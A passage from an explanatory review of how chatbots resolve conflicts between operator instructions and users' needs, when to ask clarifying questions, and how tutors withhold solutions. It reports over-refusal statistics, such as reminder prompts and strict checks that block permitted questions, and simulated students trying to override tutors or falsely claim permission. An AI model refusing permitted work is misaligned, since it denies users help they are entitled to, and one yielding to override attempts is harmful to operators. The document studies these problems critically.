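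A tutor can also withhold too much help. Pisan warns that students who meet too many refusals will go back to chatbots without guardrails, and cites early evidence that students avoid guardrails they find excessive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict tutor adds 2 marks to the exam scores of students who stay with it, but 30% leave for an ordinary chatbot and lose 10 marks. The average effect is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 10 = −1.6 marks. If a gentler tutor adds only 1 mark but just 5% of students leave, the average effect is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = +0.45 marks. Students' long-term interests therefore depend partly on whether they are satisfied enough to stay. Pisan treats unnecessary strictness as a fault. The program that checks the tutor's drafts may send back no more than 5% of replies to honest requests for help, and blocking even one of these replies outright counts as a failure.

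### No prompt covers every case

The school could try to prevent conflicts by writing better instructions, but it can't foresee every situation. The pension scheme's four instructions don't cover a widow asking about her husband's pension, a member who writes in Polish, or one who wants to complain about the chatbot. Ten such circumstances, each present or absent, make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible situations. Writing a rule for each would also make the instructions less effective, since Mu and colleagues found that models follow long lists of rules less reliably.

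Even a chatbot told to assume nothing must therefore make some assumptions. In the pension case, it has to assume that the user is asking about money in this scheme and wants an answer in the language of the question.

OpenAI fills part of the gap with defaults. It argues that a model could in theory work out the right behaviour from general principles, but doing so each time would be impractical and hard to predict. One default is to assume that users have the goals of "an average, reasonable human being" and to avoid asking trivial questions. This is sensible for a request to fix a spelling mistake, but with the pension question it could easily lead the model to presume a reader who is thinking of retirement, because the average person who asks when they can take their pension may well be. OpenAI adds that such defaults must never override explicit or implicit instructions from developers.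 If a pension scheme tells the chatbot to assume nothing about a member's age, that instruction therefore replaces the default.

### Three ways to settle a conflict

One position is that the chatbot should obey the instruction as written. An operator can then predict what the chatbot will do, test it before release and take responsibility for the result. Obedience also protects the operator's limits from users who argue well, like the simulated students who talked tutors into giving away answers. For similar reasons, OpenAI tells its models not to let a user's messages influence how they interpret higher-level rules, even if the user makes a moral argument or claims that thousands of people will die.

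Following an operator's instructions to the letter can cause problems because the operator wrote them without knowing who would use the chatbot. OpenAI gives developers broad latitude partly because it trusts that those who restrict their users too much will lose out to competitors. That may work for recipe apps, but competition does little to protect a pension scheme member, who can't switch schemes to get a better chatbot and usually can't see the instruction that produced a bad reply.

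Others think the chatbot should serve the user's evident need. The user is present and bears the consequences of a bad reply, while the operator may not read the conversation for weeks, if ever. An instruction to discuss only appointments shouldn't stop the chatbot from helping someone whose father has collapsed. This argument is very strong when the need is evident, but in most conversations the chatbot has to infer it from a few words. That is how the pension chatbot came to address a 26-year-old as someone approaching retirement. A model that already tends to over-answer will also tend to infer that more answers are needed. The rule would also make a tutoring chatbot nearly impossible to build, because a pupil with homework due tomorrow most evidently needs the solution.

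The remaining position is to follow the instruction's purpose. A chatbot that has been told why the school wants solutions withheld can give a strong hint to a pupil who is stuck and a weaker one to a pupil who hasn't tried. It can also handle cases the operator never considered. But operators rarely state their purposes, and an instruction can have several. The pension scheme may limit its chatbot to the scheme to avoid liability for wrong advice or to keep replies short. Even one sentence about the State Pension would be a mistake in the first case, but it would do no harm in the second. A model left to decide which purpose applies can pick the one that permits the answer it would have given anyway.

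Following an instruction's purpose is the best of the three positions, provided the chatbot departs from the wording only when every plausible purpose supports doing so.

 

With that restriction, the pension chatbot would leave out the State Pension, since mentioning it would conflict with at least one likely purpose. It could still tell a user where else to ask, since that is compatible with both purposes.

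The restriction also helps when users give reasons for an exception, because the chatbot can consider what would happen if the reason were false. Giving the emergency number to someone who invented a medical emergency does no harm, but a tutoring chatbot that believes a student's false claim of a teacher's approval will reveal the answer it was supposed to withhold.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

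OpenAI's latest Model Spec, dated 29 October 2026, leans towards following the purpose of an instruction. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values to judge well when their instructions don't cover a situation. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI faults a model that "follows instructions only literally, or optimizes for immediate approval". It also faults one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because that model replaces the person's judgement with its own. A model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as the user's decision. OpenAI applies the same approach to developers' instructions.

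Several examples in the new version concern when the model should ask. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who once told ChatGPT to stop them ordering sweets on impulse and now asks for a chocolate cake. The model should ask one question, then place the order if the user confirms the exception. If the same user wants cupcakes for a child's class, it should ask nothing, presumably because that isn't an impulse. Mowshowitz quotes an example in which a user wants chicken pad thai and an old order confirmation mentions a severe peanut allergy. The model should ask whether to add a note to the order. Clubic also reports that when a user wants a marketing plan involving three restaurants they named in earlier conversations, the model should use those names without asking again.

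In these examples, a question is worth asking when a request may conflict with something the user said earlier or when a wrong guess could do harm, which agrees with the value-of-information rule. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The peanut allergy example supports this objection, since few people would argue for staying silent.

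For unclear requests in general, OpenAI in 2025 asked its models to give a robust answer or a safe guess, with stated assumptions and clarifying questions "as appropriate". This left the model to decide what was appropriate, which is the hardest part. OpenAI asked agents to be more cautious and to minimise the expected harm from mistakes they can't undo.

OpenAI also treats short job descriptions as limits on what a model should answer. In one of its 2025 examples, a developer's whole instruction is that the model is an agent for a recipe app that provides recipes and culinary advice. When a user asks for sports news, OpenAI wants the model to steer back to cooking because the request violates the spirit of the instruction. By that standard, the out-of-scope answers in *OffTopicEval* would count as failures even when the prompt only described the assistant's job.

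Anthropic's constitution lets operators restrict how Claude helps users, but not turn Claude against them. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and should point them to emergency services when a life is at risk. By that standard, the pension scheme could stop its chatbot from discussing transfers, but the chatbot would have to tell users that it couldn't help with them. The scheme could not instruct the chatbot to deny that free transfers exist.

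OpenAI makes a comparable commitment that people should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information in ChatGPT and its other consumer products. It encourages developers who build on its models to follow the same principle but doesn't require them to.

### Four hard cases

Suppose an operator tells a chatbot that its users are children aged 7 to 11, and a user starts asking about maternity leave. The operator described the users but didn't say how to treat anyone else, so the instruction doesn't settle what the chatbot should do. The user evidently needs an adult's answer. But the operator probably wants replies to be safe and easy for children, and a child could be pretending to be an adult or reading over a parent's shoulder.

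Whether a chatbot should answer can depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose the conversation makes it 90% likely that the user is an adult, and a useful answer to an adult is worth 1. If an explanation of maternity leave would merely confuse a child, a harm of 0.5, answering is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.85, so the chatbot should answer. If the user asks for betting tips, and giving them to a child would do a harm of 20, answering is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so the chatbot should decline and say that it can't help with betting here. Models can fail even in the easier of these two cases, as DeepSeek V4 Pro did in the forum experiment with mismatched readers.

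Sometimes one reply suits both adults and children. In OpenAI's example, a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real. A plain "no" would presume that no child is listening. OpenAI recommends replying that some people believe in her and some don't, and that what matters is the feeling of finding a surprise in the morning.

Suppose a dental practice's scheduling bot is instructed to book appointments and discuss nothing else, and a user writes that her father has collapsed in the practice's car park. The bot should tell her to call emergency services and alert the staff, even though its instructions, read literally, only allow it to offer an appointment. She needs that help, and any purpose the practice could plausibly have requires giving it. The bot should keep its reply to a sentence or two, since a list of possible causes would waste time she doesn't have.

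A message such as "My face has swollen up. Can I come in on Thursday?" is harder to answer because its urgency is less obvious. The swelling may be able to wait, or it may be about to affect the patient's breathing. The bot can tell the patient to call emergency services at once if they have trouble breathing or swallowing, and otherwise offer the practice's earliest appointment. This reply goes slightly beyond scheduling, but it doesn't require a diagnosis, and the patient can judge the urgency by checking for those symptoms.

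An operator may also forbid questions. The chatbot still doesn't have to guess, because it has two other responses to an underspecified request left. The pension chatbot could reply, "If you are retiring, you can draw your pension from 60. If you are leaving within two years of joining, you can get your contributions back now." This obeys the instruction and gives the member the right answer whichever they meant. Adding "Tell me which applies to you" would avoid a question mark, but it would defeat the purpose of the instruction if the operator forbade questions because the chatbot sends one-off emails that nobody can reply to.

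A ban on clarifying questions does more damage when a request has many possible readings, or when the chatbot takes actions as well as writes. An agent that can't ask which of two pension pots to transfer should leave both alone and report what information is missing, because the member can ask again later but may not be able to reverse a transfer.

Finally, an operator may tell a chatbot to answer everything. Unless the wording is as strict as in Kumar's study, the operator most likely wants to stop the chatbot from dismissing people's questions. A best guess with a clear warning serves that purpose, and so does a reply such as "The scheme's records don't give that date, but its office may be able to find it."

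If the software accepts only a bare answer, such as yes or no to whether a member qualifies for a pension, the chatbot can't add a warning. A member could resign because of a wrong "yes", whereas a wrong guess in a quiz might be harmless. Inventing members' entitlements serves no legitimate purpose of a pension scheme, so the chatbot should break the format and send the case to a person. OpenAI's new Model Spec takes a similar position on a broader instruction. In an example that Clubic describes, a user tells ChatGPT to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means, and the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The model may not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay.

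## What reduces these behaviours, and at what cost

To make the pension chatbot ask more questions and say less, the operator can rewrite its prompt, the developer can change its training, or either can add software that checks each reply before the member sees it. All three approaches have worked in experiments, but each tends to replace one fault with another, usually needless questions or refusals of permitted requests.

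### Adding instructions to the prompt

To write a prompt for GPT-3.5, Shaikh and colleagues read 160 cases in which a person had used a grounding act and the model had not. Most often, the model had failed to acknowledge what someone had said (44%) or to ask for more information (27%). They told the model in the prompt to do both, and to ask for clarification when necessary.

In emotional support conversations, the prompt roughly quadrupled the model's follow-up questions, to about 50% more than people asked. The paper's conclusion that the timing hardly improved is a little harsh, because the model's agreement with people on when to ask follow-up questions rose from 12 to 26, on a scale where two people score about 36. The main failure was in clarifying questions, which stayed rare and badly timed.

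Similarly, when Dutta and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to ask about any ambiguity, it made fewer wrong assumptions but asked far more repeated questions.

To keep single-purpose assistants within their limits, Lei and colleagues tested two reminders that software adds after each user message. The policy reminder tells the model to forget the text above, focus on the system prompt and then respond appropriately. The query reminder tells it to rewrite the request in its shortest form before responding, which should strip away any disguise. The English results varied greatly between models:

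| Model and reminder | Permitted questions accepted | Plain out-of-scope questions refused | Disguised ones refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B, none | 99.62% | 69.73% | 4.21% |
| Llama-3.3 70B, policy | 98.29% | 98.40% | 85.43% |
| Llama-3.3 70B, query | 91.43% | 96.54% | 37.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, none | 96.67% | 98.86% | 37.32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, policy | 56.57% | 100% | 93.81% |
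| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, query | 81.93% | 100% | 70.56% |
| Gemma-3 27B, none | 73.71% | 94.22% | 18.21% |
| Gemma-3 27B, policy | 37.14% | 97.42% | 69.30% |
| Gemma-3 27B, query | 92.66% | 63.79% | 19.46% |

The policy reminder raised Llama's overall score from 53.9 to 95.0 and lowered its score on permitted questions by just over one point. GPT-5 gained about three points overall from either reminder and lost less than one point on permitted questions. Lei and colleagues' conclusion that the reminders strengthen refusals without materially harming helpfulness holds for these two models, but with the policy reminder Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused more than four in ten permitted questions and Gemma more than six in ten. In Hindi, the same reminder cut Mistral 24B's acceptance of permitted questions from 66.57% to 18.57%. The reminder's wording may partly explain these refusals, since "the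 above text" includes the user's question, and a model that disregards the question can't tell that it is permitted.

Suppose an operator using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite receives 1,000 messages, of which 950 are permitted questions and 50 are disguised out-of-scope requests. By these rates, the policy reminder would prevent 28 out-of-scope answers and add 381 refusals of permitted questions. If the 50 requests were undisguised, it would prevent fewer than one out-of-scope answer. An operator should therefore test a reminder on permitted questions before using it, in every language the chatbot serves.

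Lei and colleagues also adjusted the internal states of three small models. This raised the models' scores by 3 to 17 points on two assistants, but the researchers had to search for the right setting separately for each combination of model and assistant.

### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

Zhang, Knox and Choi label preferences after a second turn, when it is clear whether a clarifying question has paid off:

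1. They take a question for which annotators gave several answers, and treat each answer as the one that a particular simulated user wants.
2. The model writes six clarifying questions, and a version trained to answer directly supplies one answer.
3. Each simulated user replies to each clarifying question.
4. A model uses each reply to give a final answer.
5. Each clarifying question scores the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted. The direct answer scores the share of users it already satisfies.
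6. The responses are ranked by score, with the direct answer ahead in a tie, and DPO trains the model on the resulting pairs.

In the invented pension example, 70% of raters preferred the direct answer when they saw only one reply. If the labels instead depended on the final answer, the direct answer would score 0.7, because it is right for the 70% of members who are retiring. The clarifying question would score 0.95, because it leads to the right answer 95% of the time. The same optimisation that made direct answers dominate would then favour the question.

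The tie-break is meant to prevent needless questions, but it doesn't account for the user's time. If 95% of members were retiring, both responses would score 0.95 and the direct answer would win. But at 94%, the question would win by 0.01, even though the rule for when to ask would probably favour answering. The method also gives every reading equal weight, however rare it is. With two readings, the direct answer would score 0.5 instead of 0.7, which overstates the benefit of asking for a typical user.

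Zhang, Knox and Choi report that two-turn labels improved F1 by 4.5, 5.6 and 4.4 points for the three small models, compared with labels from a reward model trained on single replies. F1 is an accuracy measure from 0 to 100 that combines precision, the share of the model's answers that users wanted, with recall, the share of wanted answers that the model gave.

These scores come from models that asked a clarifying question every time, even for the 40% of test questions with only one interpretation. Versions that could choose whether to ask did so 56% to 61% of the time and kept only about a third of the improvement over direct answers. For Llama 2, the version that chose scored 24.3, while asking equally often but at random scored 23.4, so most of its benefit came from asking more often and little from choosing when to ask.

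Some of the gain may also come from hints in the simulated user's replies. Always asking for clarification raised Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3 even on unambiguous questions. The simulated user knew the right answer, and although the researchers discarded replies that stated it, the remaining replies could still have narrowed down the possibilities.

### Rewarding the whole conversation

A reward can also look further ahead than one question. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, had GPT-4o mini play the user and continue the conversation for a few turns after each candidate reply. The reward for the reply is the average score of those continuations:

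R = S − min(λT, 1) + J

S measures how well the final result meets the user's goal. T is the number of tokens in the conversation, and λ sets the length penalty, which can't exceed 1. J is a judge model's score from 0 to 1 for qualities such as interactivity.

In one example, a user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model's function also converted the text to lower case and removed common words, which the user hadn't requested. A judge that scored single replies for helpfulness rated this answer above a reply that asked about the user's needs. The reply with questions received the higher reward when the reward was based on continued conversations.

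Wu and colleagues used this reward to train Llama 3.1 8B. On hard mathematics problems in simulated conversations, training raised the share of correct final answers from 11.0% to 16.5%. Encouraging the untrained model to ask questions with a prompt raised it only to 12.5%. The team also asked 201 people to write a document with the untrained, prompted or trained model. Compared with the untrained model, the trained one raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. With the prompted model, people took about 6% longer than with the untrained one, and one participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over."

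The trained model also asked more needless questions. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on about 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, and answered 72.32% of clear questions directly, down from 90.40%. If 23% of 1,000 messages were ambiguous, the training would add 84 useful questions and 139 needless ones. The two numbers would be equal if a third of messages were ambiguous. This test used a different task from the training, so training on the same task might give a better balance. The reward may also encourage too many questions, because J can reward interaction that doesn't improve the result.

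### Rewarding useful questions

Two studies from 2026 reward questions for the information they recover. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained CLARITI, a small model that asks the user questions before a separate agent starts repairing code. Running the agent to score every set of questions would have taken too much compute, so they used four scores that needed less. Questions scored higher if the user's report didn't already answer them, they were specific to the problem, the user could probably answer them, and they sought the kinds of information that most affected success.

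The agent solved 22.4% of 250 tasks with incomplete descriptions when it had no clarification, and 41.6% when it had the full descriptions. CLARITI's questions raised the rate to 36.8%, recovering three quarters of the loss. GPT-5's questions raised it to 35.6%, only three fewer tasks, but GPT-5 asked 5.1 questions per task and CLARITI asked 3.0. Removing the score for answerable questions lowered the success rate to 24.4%, barely above the rate without clarification.

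Only about 37% of CLARITI's questions were about missing information that the full description contained. A real user may know more than the description includes, or may struggle with questions that the simulated user answered easily. CLARITI also has trouble detecting gaps that only someone who understands the code in depth would see.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on descriptions of photographs with up to 15 details removed. The model questioned a simulated user, then wrote a full description for an image generator. Its reward was the share of removed details it recovered. When the simulated user answered one question per missing detail, training raised recovery from 27.7% to 78.2%. Without questions, recovery stayed at about 14%, so the improvement came from asking better questions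 rather than guessing better.

The researchers then tested the model with 76 people, who tried to recreate a photograph and could stop answering at any time. With the trained model, people answered 2.8 questions per image instead of 4.9 and finished 18% sooner, and the images were somewhat closer to the target. But the questions were about 21 words longer, and people read and wrote more in total. The participants could also look at the photograph throughout. A pension member may not know which details matter or may not have decided what to do.

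After training, the model also tended to ask too few questions when it could decide when to stop, and recovery in the simulated tests fell by 7 to 13 percentage points. Training it with impatient simulated users did not clearly improve its results with impatient users later.

### Training tutors to withhold solutions

A tutor's reward has to balance the student's progress against how much the tutor reveals, because a tutor rewarded only for the student's final answer could give it away, and one rewarded only for withholding could refuse to help. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) have a simulated student attempt a mathematics problem before and after the tutoring conversation. Judge models also check whether the tutor leaked the answer and whether its replies were helpful.

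Under the leakage check's prompt, a tutor leaks if it gives the final answer or solves key steps without involving the student. Searching for the final answer alone would miss the second kind of leak. But training against simulated students doesn't guarantee that a tutor will resist a determined one. When Zhao and colleagues pressured TutorRL-7B, which was trained this way, it leaked as often as the model it was built from.

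### Checking replies outside the model

In Pisan's August 2026 programming tutor, ordinary code, not the language model, decides how much the tutor may reveal. For each message, the code sets a limit on an eight-level scale of help. It uses the student's record but not what the student writes, so students can't raise the limit by arguing. Students who have mastered less of the material get a higher limit, and students taking an exam get almost no help.

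A language model then writes a reply, and a detector, also ordinary code, removes any C++ solutions. On risky turns, a separate judge model, which isn't given the student's message either, compares the draft with the ceiling. If the judge rejects the draft, the tutor rewrites it once. If the rewrite still triggers the detector, the student gets a stock reply that points to the next step.

Pisan tested the tutor with scripted students. Some were honestly stuck, and others demanded the answer, claimed to have permission or tried to override the instructions. The tutor had to keep at least 95% of replies under pressure within the ceiling, while the judge could send back no more than 5% of replies to honest requests. Each round of fixes exposed subtler faults:

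| Run | Replies to honest requests sent back | Replies under pressure within the ceiling | Faults to fix next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | about 77% | Fragments of solution code; ceilings too low for honest debugging |
| 2 | 43% | 96% | Invented citations; code where the ceiling forbade it |
| 3 | 0% | 96% | Naming the exact bug in words; a judge that rejected general programming facts |
| Final | 0% | 100% | None found |

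The first run originally showed only 54% of replies within the ceiling. Half the apparent violations were false, because the model that audited the replies hadn't been given the course materials they cited. The rate of returned replies was high because the code gave confident students low ceilings to make them work harder, which left no room for a useful hint when they brought in broken code. Pisan raised the ceiling for these requests so the tutor could describe the approach in words. Later, the tutor obeyed its ban on code but told students exactly which symbol was wrong, so Pisan instructed it to point to the area of the mistake and ask a leading question.

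The final scores are weaker evidence than they look. Each run had only about two dozen turns. Even if all of them had been honest requests and none had been sent back, the true rate of sending back honest requests could still be as high as about 12%, above the 5% limit. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% would take 59 honest requests with none sent back. Pisan also used failures on the scripted turns to choose the fixes, so new students could expose other problems. No real students took part, and the study didn't measure learning.

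A stricter check can remove most of what makes a tutor useful. Kadir (2026), in *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors*, applied one to 599 replies from a Gemini 3.5 tutor. A panel of three judge models flagged 181 of the original replies as leaks, and none after the check. But the check replaced 581 replies with stock ones, including at least 400 that the panel hadn't flagged. Average helpfulness fell from 1.92 to 1.30 on a scale from 1 to 2. A simple program that always offered a template hint also had no flagged leaks and scored slightly higher for helpfulness, at 1.37.

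Some answers may have leaked even though the panel found none. In a later test of a somewhat different check, three people rated a sample of conversations and judged that 27% leaked without the check and 13% with it. The panel had flagged only about a tenth of the conversations that most raters called leaks. All three raters also found the checked replies less helpful.

### Comparing the costs

These studies used different models and tasks, so their figures show the kind of cost each remedy brings but can't rank the remedies:

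| Remedy | Needless questions | Needless refusals or lost help | Delay | Expense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | GPT-3.5 asked half as many follow-up questions again as people did | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted 57% of permitted questions, down from 97% | Writers took about 6% longer with a prompt that encouraged questions | A few more words to process with each message |
| Training | CollabLLM questioned 28% of clear requests, up from 10% | Likely if the reward covers only withholding | Writers took 10% less time, and people recreating images took 18% less | Many simulated conversations and a training run for each model |
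| Outside check | Possible when stock replies ask for the student's next step | Kadir's strict check replaced 97% of replies | An extra model call on some turns, and sometimes a rewrite | Engineering work, and extra model calls for as long as the service runs |

A prompt is the easiest remedy to try and to reverse. Training takes many more resources at the start, but the image study suggests that savings during use can offset some of this, since its trained model used about half as many tokens per image as the untrained one. Of the three remedies, only training made conversations faster for real users in these studies.

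An outside check works best when a program can recognise the fault. A few lines of code could enforce the pension scheme's three-sentence limit by sending back any reply that was too long. But no simple test can show whether the chatbot should have asked a question, so enforcing that instruction depends more on the model itself or on a judge that can make mistakes.

### Remedies for a presumed reader

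None of these training methods or outside checks targets the presumed reader, and most of the available evidence comes from tests of prompts. Naming the reader helped in tests by Arif and colleagues, and listing what a reply must explain helped in tests by Jiang and colleagues. However, an instruction not to use the reader's identity gave inconsistent results. The pension scheme's instruction to assume nothing is still largely untested.

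Researchers could adapt the image study's method by hiding the user's country or age instead of a detail in a photograph, and rewarding the model for asking about it only when it changed the answer. They could also adapt an outside check by giving a second model the system prompt, the conversation and the draft reply, and having it list every fact about the reader that the draft relies on. The second model would then send back drafts that relied on unsupported facts, for example by saying "As you are approaching retirement". The check would also need testing on good replies, because an overly strict one could reject "At 55" for assuming that the member reads English.
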